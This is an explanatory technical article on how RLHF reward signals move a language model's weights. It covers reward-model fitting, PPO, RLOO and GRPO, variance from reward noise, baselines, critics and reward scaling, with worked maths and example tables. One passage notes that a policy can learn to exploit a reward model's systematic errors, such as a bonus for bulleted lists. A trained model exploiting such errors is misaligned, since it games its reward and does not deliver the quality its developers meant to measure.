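# Reward noise, reward scale and variance in policy-gradient training, and why they make RLHF fragile

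## How a reward changes a language model's weights

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that it produces responses people prefer. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its weights, the billions of numbers inside the network, determine the probability of every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. RLHF changes the weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. A second network, the reward model, scores responses in place of people, who cannot rate every response used in training.

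*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions, mostly by having it imitate example answers. They then collect human comparisons between responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm samples responses, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the weights. OpenAI used this method to train ChatGPT, whose release in 2022 made RLHF widely known. Developers now combine RLHF with a newer, related method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program such as an answer checker or a set of unit tests supplies the score.

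### From human comparisons to a score

An annotator sees a prompt $x$ and two responses, and picks the better one. To turn many such choices into a score for a single response, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a score $r(x,y)$ and makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

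When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of three points to 95%. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula by assuming that an annotator perceives each response's score plus a random disturbance and picks the response with the larger total. If the disturbances are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the formula follows exactly. A score difference therefore reflects how consistently people choose one response over the other, which is not quite the same as how much better that response is, since everyone may agree on a trivial improvement.

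The reward model is normally a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Training lowers the loss $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$ on each comparison, where $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.05 when the chosen response leads by three points and 3.05 when it trails by three, so the pairs scored in the wrong order have the most effect on the weights.

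This loss depends only on the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding ten points to every response to a prompt therefore leaves the loss unchanged, and as Zeng and colleagues point out, no unique reward function fits the data best until someone fixes the score of a reference response. The loss also sets no upper limit on the differences, because it keeps falling, though ever more slowly, as the scores of a correctly ordered pair move further apart.

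### The objective

The model in training is the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. Mathematically it is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. RLHF looks for the weights that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. The penalty is a weight $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's responses.

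Without this penalty, the optimiser could move the policy towards text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the scores may mean very little. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, call the penalty crucial because optimising the reward model without it makes the policy's text less coherent. The score $r$ is a proxy reward. The formula does not include the true reward, which is the quality that $r$ is supposed to measure.

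If the policy could take any shape at all, the best one would have a simple form, which Zeng and colleagues give as

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each response's new probability is its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, then rescaled so that the probabilities of all responses sum to one.

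### One training step

Training approaches that optimum in many small steps. In each step the program draws prompts from a dataset and samples several responses to each from the current policy. The reward model scores every response. The program then works out how probable the same text is under the policy and under the reference model, and subtracts the KL charge from the score:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

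It subtracts a baseline from $R$, which is an estimate of the reward to expect on this prompt. The difference is the advantage, which measures how much better the response did than expected. The table below shows four responses to one prompt, with invented numbers and $\beta = 0.1$. The last two columns show the advantage under two algorithms, RLOO and GRPO, explained below.

| Response | Score $r$ | $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ | KL charge | $R$ | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
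|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 6 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.20 | 1.48 |
| B | 1.0 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| C | 0.0 | −1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.53 | −0.80 |
| D | −0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −1.07 | −1.03 |

The penalty reduces Response A's reward the most because the policy already gives that response a much higher probability than the reference model does. It slightly increases Response C's reward because the policy gives that response a lower probability than the reference model does.

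The weights now have to move. The oldest rule for this is REINFORCE, which estimates the gradient (the direction of steepest improvement in the objective) as

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big[\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is a vector with one entry per weight. Moving the weights in its direction makes the response $y$ more probable, whether $y$ is good or bad. Only the other factor, the reward $R$, carries information about quality. Its sign determines whether the update makes $y$ more or less probable, and its size determines how far the weights move. The gradient is an average over the policy's own responses, which training estimates with the mean over one batch. Replacing $R$ with $R - b$, where $b$ is the baseline, leaves the average gradient unchanged and can make the batch estimate much less noisy.

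*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the policy-gradient update as the gradient of ordinary imitation training, with each response weighted by its reward. The reward therefore scales the update from each response, so an error in the reward directly affects the weights. The textbook identifies two practical problems with the plain method: each batch of responses can be used for only one update, and one large step along a noisy gradient can destroy the model.

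### PPO, RLOO and GRPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) addresses both problems. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it for simulated robots and video games. It gets its baseline from a critic, a second network that predicts the reward still to come. In RLHF the critic makes a prediction at every token, and the advantage is roughly the gap between what followed and the prediction. PPO then takes several gradient steps on one batch, and to keep those steps small it clips a ratio. Let $\rho$ be a token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the program sampled the batch. The objective for that token is

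$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $A$ is the advantage. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token with negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. Changes in the wrong direction stay unclipped, so the algorithm can still undo them.

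On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a KL penalty. The second average was negative because training went badly wrong on one task. Those policies were tiny networks trained from scratch, whereas RLHF starts from a capable language model. When Ahmadian and colleagues turned clipping off in RLHF on 7-billion-parameter Llama models, learning barely changed. With clipping on, it had taken effect less than 5% of the time.

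REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues brought to RLHF from earlier work, doesn't use a critic. The program samples several responses to the same prompt, and the baseline for each is the mean reward of the others. In the table, response A has a reward of 1.4 and the mean for B, C and D is 0.2, so A's advantage is 1.2. Every token in A gets this advantage. The gradient estimate remains correct on average because a response's own reward isn't used in its baseline.

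*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on training a model for mathematics, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which also compares responses to one prompt. GRPO subtracts the whole group's mean score from each response's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. It keeps PPO's ratio clipping but moves the KL penalty from the reward to a separate term in the loss, which is why the last column of the table starts from the raw scores. DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory that developed GRPO, dropped the critic partly to save memory and partly because a critic is hard to train token by token when the score arrives only at the end. It sampled 64 responses per question instead. Lambert shows that, apart from the division and the placement of the KL penalty, the GRPO advantage is the RLOO advantage times a constant. The division is the main difference because it erases the original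 size of the gaps between scores.

### Three ways for a reward to be wrong

All these algorithms estimate a gradient from a limited sample, so their estimates can have two kinds of error, bias and variance. An estimator's bias is the difference between its average estimate and the correct value. Its variance is the average squared distance of its estimates from their own average. For example, if the correct value of one gradient entry is 2, an estimator that returns 0 or 4 with equal chance has no bias and a variance of 4. An estimator that always returns 1.5 has a bias of −0.5 and no variance. On a single batch, the first is off by 2 and the second by 0.5. Averaging over a hundred independent batches reduces the first estimator's typical error to 0.2 but leaves the second's at 0.5.

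Errors in the reward can be divided in a similar way. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as random if it is independent of the prompt and the response, given the response's true quality. For example, a checker makes random errors if it reverses each verdict with 20% probability. More samples average these errors out, but the difference in reward that the policy learns from is still smaller. If correct responses should earn 1 and wrong ones 0, they now earn 0.8 and 0.2 on average, which reduces the difference from 1 to 0.6.

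A repeated error depends on features of the response; Egashira and colleagues call it "systematic". For example, a reward model might add half a point to every answer containing a bulleted list, however many the program samples. This rewards the policy for writing lists, so the error becomes more common as training goes on. Random error rates, by contrast, stay constant whatever the policy does. The distinction is less clear for a real reward model, because a fixed network gives the same text the same score every time. Its errors count as random only to the extent that they follow no pattern the policy could learn.

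The third fault is wrong scale, where the scores put the responses in the right order but the differences between them are too large or too small for the other settings of the run. The formula for the optimal policy contains the reward only as $r/\beta$, so doubling every score keeps their order but changes the optimum as much as halving the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$. Bradley-Terry training does not prevent this, because it leaves the scores unbounded.

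Calling RLHF fragile means that small changes in the reward, or in how the algorithm processes it, cause failed runs or a worse final model. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) reported that training with PPO failed repeatedly and was very sensitive to settings. They also found that the reward curve was a poor guide to whether a run was stable, and that response length, the KL divergence and perplexity (how predictable the text is to a language model) were better guides. Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) thought the danger was overstated for models that start out well trained.

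The reward model may explain part of the disagreement. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models in successive stages of reinforcement learning, lists several methods for stabilising RLHF, including squeezing the scores into the range from −1 to 1. With a stronger, 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without these methods and the results were as good or slightly better. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the earlier experiments used a different policy as well as a 7-billion-parameter reward model.

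### Evidence from tasks with known answers

In RLHF, nobody can directly measure how wrong a reward is. The true reward is a human judgement, and the reward model exists because that judgement is too expensive to collect for every response. With arithmetic, though, an experimenter can take a checker that is always right, corrupt its verdicts at a chosen rate, train a policy on them and track the policy's real accuracy. Egashira and colleagues did this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models random errors mathematically with a single quantity, J, which is the share of correct responses the checker accepts minus the share of wrong ones it accepts. The coin-tossing checker above has a J of 0.6. Learning goes in the right direction while J is positive and stops when J reaches zero.

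These results are relevant to RLHF because it uses the same update. The reward multiplies the gradient whether a program or a neural network computes that reward, and a policy can learn to exploit a repeated error in either. There is also a little direct evidence. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, cites work on learning from preferences in which noise tied to features of the data badly hurt a method designed to withstand noise.

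Results from training on verifiable rewards probably predict the direction of an effect in RLHF better than its size. A right-or-wrong reward has only two values, so experiments with it cannot show what happens when a reward model's scores are spread too widely. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) proposes a correction for random errors, but had to convert reward-model scores to "right" or "wrong" before applying it. According to Lambert, many developers also switch off the KL penalty when they train on verifiable rewards, which removes one of the parts of RLHF that interact with reward scale. The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, most of the tasks are mathematical, and the survey largely leaves out reward models fitted to human preferences.

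## Why the gradient estimate is noisy, and what baselines remove

A policy-gradient estimate is noisy for two reasons. Each update uses a few hundred responses sampled from the enormous number the policy could write, and a different sample would have given a different gradient. The reward adds more noise if two equally good responses can get different scores. Baselines reduce the variance from sampling, sometimes to almost nothing, but they can't remove the variance from a noisy reward.

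### Splitting the variance

Take a single prompt, and write $\psi(y)$ for $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the direction in which the weights must move to make response $y$ more probable. Statisticians call this the score function, which has nothing to do with the reward model's score. Suppose the training reward is $r(y) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a random error with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ for every response. One response then gives the gradient estimate $g = (r + \varepsilon)\psi$. Its mean is still $\mathbb{E}[r\psi]$, because the error averages to zero. To get its variance, added up over all the weights, start from the squared length of $g$:

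$$\|g\|^2 = r^2\|\psi\|^2 + 2r\varepsilon\|\psi\|^2 + \varepsilon^2\|\psi\|^2$$

The middle term averages to zero and the last one to $\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\|\psi\|^2$. Subtracting the squared length of the mean leaves

$$\mathrm{Var}(g) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(r\psi)}_{\text{sampling}} + \underbrace{\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\|\psi\|^2}_{\text{reward noise}}$$

The sampling part would exist even with a perfect reward. The noise part is the variance of the reward error times the mean squared score function, so the same error adds more variance when small changes in the weights greatly change the probabilities of responses. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, proved a similar split for problems with many decisions in a row, where the extra part comes from estimating the future reward from a single run instead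 of knowing its average.

Averaging over $n$ independent responses divides both parts of the variance by $n$. A real batch also contains many prompts with different average gradients, which adds a third part that baselines don't affect. A reward model always gives the same text the same score, so the formula fits it only to the extent that its errors vary without pattern across responses.

### An example with two responses

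Suppose the policy can give only two responses, A and B, and a single weight, the logit $z$, sets the probability of A to $1/(1+e^{-z})$. At $z = 0$, each response has probability 0.5, and the score function is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. If A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0, sampling A gives a gradient estimate of 0.5 and sampling B gives 0. The estimate has a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.0625.

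If we add 10 to both rewards, A is still one point better than B and the mean gradient is still 0.25. But the two possible estimates are now 5.5 and −5, so half of all samples push the logit hard in the wrong direction.

| Rewards of A and B | Baseline | Reward noise $\sigma$ | Variance of one estimate | Samples for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | none | 0 | 0.0625 | 100 |
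| 11 and 10 | none | 0 | 27.6 | 44,100 |
| 11 and 10 | 10.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 and 10 | 10.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 400 |

Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 leaves advantages of 0.5 and −0.5. Both responses then give a gradient estimate of exactly 0.25, so one sample is enough. Reward noise with a standard deviation of 1 adds a variance of $1^2 \times 0.25 = 0.25$, which no choice of baseline can lower. Estimating the gradient of 0.25 with a standard error of 0.025 then takes $0.25 / 0.025^2 = 400$ samples. If the noise is normally distributed, 31% of single-sample estimates have the wrong sign.

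The number of samples needed grows with the square of the ratio between the noise and the reward gap. Noise of 2 on a one-point gap would require 1,600 samples, and so would noise of 1 on a half-point gap.

### Why a baseline leaves the mean alone

The proof takes one line. For any number $b$ that doesn't depend on the sampled response,

$$\mathbb{E}[b\,\psi(y)] = b\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

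The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so the policy can't make every response more likely at once. A bonus that every response receives therefore pushes the weights in directions that cancel on average. In a small batch they don't cancel exactly, which produced the variance of 27.6.

In *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, Williams (1992) named the REINFORCE family of algorithms and proved that their average update follows the gradient with any baseline that is independent of the sampled output, given the weights and the input. The baseline may depend on the prompt, on past batches or on other responses to the same prompt. If it used the response's own reward, the update could be badly wrong. For example, with $b = r(y)$ every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing.

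The same algebra explains the last row of the table. Replacing $r$ with $r - b$ changes the sampling part of the variance to $\mathrm{Var}((r-b)\psi)$ but leaves $\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\|\psi\|^2$ unchanged.

### The best baseline and the average reward

Williams had no mathematical basis for preferring one baseline over another, and noted only a general belief that a running average of past rewards helped. Greensmith and colleagues worked out the best choice. For a single prompt their result is

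$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\|\psi\|^2\, r\big]}{\mathbb{E}\|\psi\|^2}$$

and any other baseline adds a variance of $\mathbb{E}\|\psi\|^2\,(b - b^*)^2$. The best baseline is therefore an average of the rewards in which responses with a large score function count for more. The more common choice is the value function, the plain average $\mathbb{E}[r]$. The two agree when the size of the score function is unrelated to the reward.

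The value function and $b^*$ can be far apart. Suppose A has probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, with rewards of 1 and 0 and no noise. The value function is 0.9, but $b^*$ is 0.1, because sampling the rare response B moves the logit nine times as far per unit of reward as sampling A. The variance is zero with $b^*$, 0.0009 with no baseline, and 0.0576 with the value function, which is 64 times the variance with no baseline. Adding 10 to both rewards raises the variance without a baseline to 9.2 but leaves it at 0.0576 with the value function. The average reward is therefore a safe baseline, though not the best one, because it shifts with the rewards.

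Recent papers on language models often miss this distinction. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) and *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) both call the value function the baseline that minimises variance, which is true only under the special condition above. Using the average is more practical, though, because computing $b^*$ requires the squared length of each response's own gradient over billions of weights, and training code normally computes only the sum of the gradients over a batch.

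Response length is an easy-to-compute approximation for the squared score function. Each token adds a term to $\psi$, and these terms are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add up and the total tends to be larger for long responses. Xu and Ding describe a method by Hao and colleagues that uses this to weight the rewards in the baseline by length.

### Baselines from other responses

RLOO's leave-one-out baseline, the mean reward of the other $k-1$ responses to the prompt, avoids the need to predict anything. After some rearranging, the whole RLOO estimate becomes

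$$\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(R_i - \bar R)\,\psi_i$$

where $\bar R$ is the mean of all $k$ rewards. This is the ordinary sample covariance between reward and score function. The policy gradient is the true covariance between them, since $\psi$ has mean zero.

The covariance form also shows how much variance noisy rewards add when they are used in the baseline. With a baseline known in advance, reward noise contributes $\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\|\psi\|^2/k$ to the variance of the group's estimate. With a leave-one-out baseline, it contributes $\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\|\psi\|^2/(k-1)$, as if the group had one response fewer. The leave-one-out baseline therefore doubles the noise term with two responses per prompt, raises it by a third with four, and raises it by less than 2% with the 64 used for DeepSeekMath.

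GRPO reduces sampling variance in the same way by subtracting the group's mean reward, but it also divides by the standard deviation. Neither method produces a gradient from a prompt whose responses all earn the same reward.

Xu and Ding object that a mean over a few responses is a noisy estimate of the value function, and that comparing responses in groups makes fast ones wait for slow ones. Their method uses a running estimate of the policy's success rate on each prompt as its baseline, and samples one response at a time. The estimate discounts old results more heavily the more the policy has changed since it last attempted the prompt. On five hard mathematics benchmarks, a Qwen3-8B model trained this way scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average than one trained with GRPO. The method also normalised advantages over the whole batch and favoured prompts of medium difficulty, so the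 gain can't be attributed to the baseline alone.

The amount of new information may also grow more slowly than the number of responses per prompt. Mishra and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model on school mathematics with groups of two, four or eight responses, and measured how many independent directions the responses' gradients covered. The effective number was about two for every group size, though only the results for four and eight are informative, because two responses can't cover more than two directions. The model still learned faster with the larger groups, which is consistent with extra responses mainly making the estimate more accurate along the same few directions.

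### The critic and the λ dial

A group-mean baseline gives every token in a response the same advantage. PPO's critic can in principle assign credit more precisely, because it predicts the final reward again at each token. If the prediction jumps after a decisive step in a proof, the tokens in that step can get most of the credit.

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), the standard way to turn a critic's predictions into advantages, starts from the one-step surprises. Write $V_t$ for the critic's prediction just before token $t$ and $r_t$ for any reward given at that token. As Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, present the method, with future rewards undiscounted,

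$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad \hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The setting $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$ all the intermediate predictions cancel, and the advantage is the reward received minus $V_t$, so the critic serves only as a baseline. At $\lambda = 0$ only the next surprise counts, and the critic's next prediction replaces everything that happens afterwards. This lowers the variance, because randomness in the remaining tokens no longer affects the estimate, but any error in that prediction biases the gradient.

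A three-token response with a final reward of 1 shows the difference. The numbers are invented, and the KL charge is left out.

| Token | Critic's prediction before it | Surprise $\delta$ | Advantage, $\lambda = 0$ | Advantage, $\lambda = 0.95$ | Advantage, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.40 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

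If the prediction of 0.2 is a mistake and the response was really 90% likely to succeed at that point, then token 2 was a good choice. With $\lambda = 0$, training still makes token 2 less likely, and does so every time the critic repeats the mistake. With $\lambda = 1$, the mistake affects only token 3, where it acts as a poor baseline. This adds variance but no bias, because the critic made the prediction before the policy chose token 3.

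Long responses make values of $\lambda$ below 1 riskier. The final reward enters the advantage of a token $n$ steps earlier with weight $\lambda^n$. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the weight for a token 100 steps earlier is 0.6%. The training signal for early tokens in a long answer therefore comes almost entirely from comparing the critic's predictions with its own later predictions.

### How critics fail

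Li and colleagues looked for this kind of error in a Qwen3-4B model that they trained with PPO on mathematics problems. They estimated the true value at selected points in a response by sampling many continuations and counting how often the policy reached the right answer. The true value often changed sharply within a response, but the critic's predictions stayed comparatively flat and sometimes moved in the opposite direction. In a maze game where the true values were known exactly, the predictions became smoother and less accurate as the maze grew.

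There are two proposed explanations for why a critic predicts similar values across a response. The first is that when the only reward comes at the end and $\lambda = 1$, the critic trains towards the same target $R$ at every token. Its squared error, averaged over the response, is the squared gap between its mean prediction and $R$ plus the variance of its predictions around that mean. The variance term penalises the critic for predicting different values at different tokens. With enough responses, the critic could still learn the true values, because they minimise the average squared error. But it learns from a limited number of responses, often just one from any given intermediate point. The second explanation is that neighbouring positions share nearly all their text, so they produce nearly the same update to the critic, and thousands of such updates make the predictions at those positions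 more alike.

The remedy was to train the critic on only three well-separated positions per response. This cut the critic's error by 36% at a point 30% of the way through a response, by 11% at 60% and by 21% at 90%, and it improved the final policy for both the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models. These runs used $\lambda = 1$, so the flat critic hadn't biased the policy gradient. It had provided roughly a single baseline for the whole response, which a group mean provides without a second network.

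The number of samples also matters. *Group Policy Gradient* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) replaced PPO's critic with group averages, one for each time step, in four standard control tasks. With four simulations in parallel, the critic scored higher on a simulated running robot (1,346 points to 1,032) and a moon-landing game (118 to 74). With 128, the group average scored higher on both (2,774 to 1,517 and 257 to 201). A critic retains information from earlier batches, which helps most when the current batch is small.

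### The case that variance matters little in RLHF

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that the concern about variance in RLHF comes from a setting that no longer applies. Earlier researchers had found REINFORCE too noisy for language tasks, but their policies started from random or weak weights. A pretrained model already gives nearly all tokens very little probability. In the Llama model they examined, after the first token of a response, the most likely next token had about 60% of the probability, and the top 16 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary had more than 90%. They reason that with so few plausible choices, destructively large and noisy updates should be rare, and accepting bias to reduce variance is not worthwhile.

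To test this, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO on dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, with $\lambda$ set to 0, 0.5, 0.95 or 1. The setting with the most variance and no bias, $\lambda = 1$, reached the highest reward, and the reward fell with each lower setting. Clipping took effect less than 5% of the time, which also suggested that the policy was changing slowly. Removing both the clipping and the probability ratio at $\lambda = 1$ turns PPO into a plain policy gradient with a learned baseline. This change either slightly improved the results or made no difference.

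They then compared the methods by win rate, using GPT-4 to judge each model's responses against reference responses.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Plain policy gradient, learned baseline | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE, running-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
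| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

Ahmadian and colleagues summarise the advantage of REINFORCE over PPO as 3.2 to 20.3 points, but their individual results range from 2.8 to 20.3 points for the plain policy gradient and from 3.1 to 23.3 for REINFORCE with a running average. The largest gap is in the Llama dialogue test, where the PPO run may have gone wrong. Its responses averaged 16 tokens, against 39 for the plain policy gradient and about 60 for RLOO.

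The $\lambda$ experiment is good evidence that a critic's bias can do more harm than its variance reduction does good, but weaker evidence that variance is harmless. RLOO reduces variance without adding bias, and with two responses per prompt it beat the running-average baseline by 3.5, 9.7 and 6.9 points. Some of that gain may come from the extra responses, and on one dataset two responses did better than four, so variance doesn't explain all the results. But if variance didn't matter, a better baseline should have made little difference.

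The responses were also short. The mean squared score function adds up over tokens, so a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens per answer can have far more gradient noise than these 2023 models, even if its next-token distributions are just as concentrated.

### Noise compared with the signal

The argument from concentrated probabilities concerns the absolute size of the variance. What decides whether a batch points the right way is the variance relative to the gradient itself. In the two-response example, let A have probability $p$, and let the best baseline remove all the sampling variance. The gradient is $p(1-p)$ times the gap between the rewards, and reward noise contributes a variance of $p(1-p)\sigma^2$. Both shrink as the policy settles on one response, but the squared gradient shrinks faster:

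$$\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{gradient}^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{p(1-p)\,(r_A - r_B)^2}$$

With a gap of 1 and $\sigma = 1$, a 10% standard error takes 400 samples at $p = 0.5$, about 1,100 at $p = 0.9$ and about 10,100 at $p = 0.99$. At $p = 0.99$, little is left to learn if A is the better response, but if B is better, training needs those samples to find a rare improvement. At least in this simple case, a concentrated policy therefore makes large random steps less likely but the gradient less reliable.

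Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, studied the same ratio in control problems, such as pushing a mass along a line towards a target. Their policies draw each action from a normal distribution whose mean depends on the current state. For linear and polynomial systems, they could compute the ratio exactly. It varied greatly across policies and usually rose as the policy approached the optimum. In the linear problems, the best policy has no randomness, so the spread $\sigma_\pi$ of the actions shrinks as the policy approaches it, and the ratio grows like $1/\sigma_\pi^2$.

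They also traced the effect on training. On the mass problem, gradient descent with the exact gradient converged smoothly, while two optimisers using sampled gradients began to oscillate near the optimum. In another system, a single inaccurate step near the optimum made the policy collapse. A larger batch only delayed the collapse, and it never happened with the exact gradient, which is strong evidence that sampling error was the cause.

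This doesn't refute Ahmadian and colleagues, because the setting is so different. Han and Yang analysed plain REINFORCE without a baseline, and nearly all their results concern normally distributed actions. The score function of a normal distribution grows without limit as the distribution narrows, and so does the variance of the gradient estimate. For a choice among tokens, the mean squared score function with respect to the logits never exceeds 1. So a language model's noise-to-signal ratio can rise without producing the enormous steps that wrecked these control policies.

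Their remarks on baselines carry over more easily. In the linear problems, an exact baseline removes the explosion, but a baseline can leave it in place if its error stays constant while the policy narrows. A critic therefore has to become more accurate as training proceeds. Li and colleagues found only part of this improvement in standard PPO. The critic got better at telling correct responses from wrong ones, but the share of its variation that lay within responses fell over training. When they trained the critic on three positions per response, both measures rose, and the policy's updates were steadier for most of the run.

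## What happens when rewards are scaled or shifted

Adding a constant to every reward usually makes no difference, because a good baseline rises by the same amount. Multiplying every reward by a constant greater than one makes the updates larger and weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward. The optimiser can largely correct the size of the updates, but not the weaker penalty. When training adds several rewards together, their relative scales influence which of them the policy learns to improve.

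### Adding a constant

The Bradley-Terry loss lets a reward model add an arbitrary offset to all the scores for a given prompt. Responses to one prompt might score around 8 and responses to another around −8, even if they are equally good. RLOO and GRPO compare responses to the same prompt, so the offsets cancel. A running average over all prompts would be close to 0 in this example and would not remove the offsets. The average gradient would still be correct, but a baseline that is off by 8 adds a variance of $64\,\mathbb{E}\|\psi\|^2$. A PPO critic can learn the offset for each prompt, but only with training.

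A constant added at every token does change the objective, because it adds more to the total reward of longer responses. At 0.01 per token, it gives a 300-token answer two points more than a 100-token answer. *Return-based Scaling* (Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar problem in Atari games. Adding a constant to each step's reward leaves the variance of the rewards unchanged, but the critic then also has to predict how long the game will last.

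### Multiplying by a constant

Ignoring the KL penalty, multiplying every reward by $c$, including any errors, multiplies the policy gradient by $c$ and its variance by $c^2$, so the number of samples needed for a given relative accuracy stays the same. In the earlier example with two responses, reward noise of 1 on a gap of 1 gave a gradient of 0.25 with a variance of 0.25. With $c = 10$ these become 2.5 and 25, and it still takes 400 samples to reach a standard error of 10% of the gradient.

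| Quantity | Factor | With $c = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | $c$ | 10 |
| Variance of the gradient estimate | $c^2$ | 100 |
| Variance divided by squared gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Critic's squared error | $c^2$ | 100 |
| KL penalty relative to the reward | $1/c$ | 0.1 |

van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, showed how the larger errors affect a critic trained with plain gradient descent. The critic's prediction is $w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the output of its lower layers and $w$ holds the weights of its last layer. The update to $w$ is proportional to the prediction error, so it doubles when the targets double. The update to the lower layers is proportional to the error times $w$, and $w$ itself has to double to fit the larger targets. Doubling the rewards therefore quadruples the updates to the lower layers, for no useful purpose.

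### What Adam cancels

In plain gradient descent, each step is the learning rate times the gradient, so multiplying the rewards by 10 has the same effect on the policy as multiplying the learning rate by 10. This may cause a stable run to start overshooting.

Developers usually train language models with Adam or a close variant. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of the squared gradient, and its step is

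$$\alpha\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying the rewards by $c$ multiplies both $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ by $c$, so the step stays the same unless the gradient is so small that $\epsilon$ matters.

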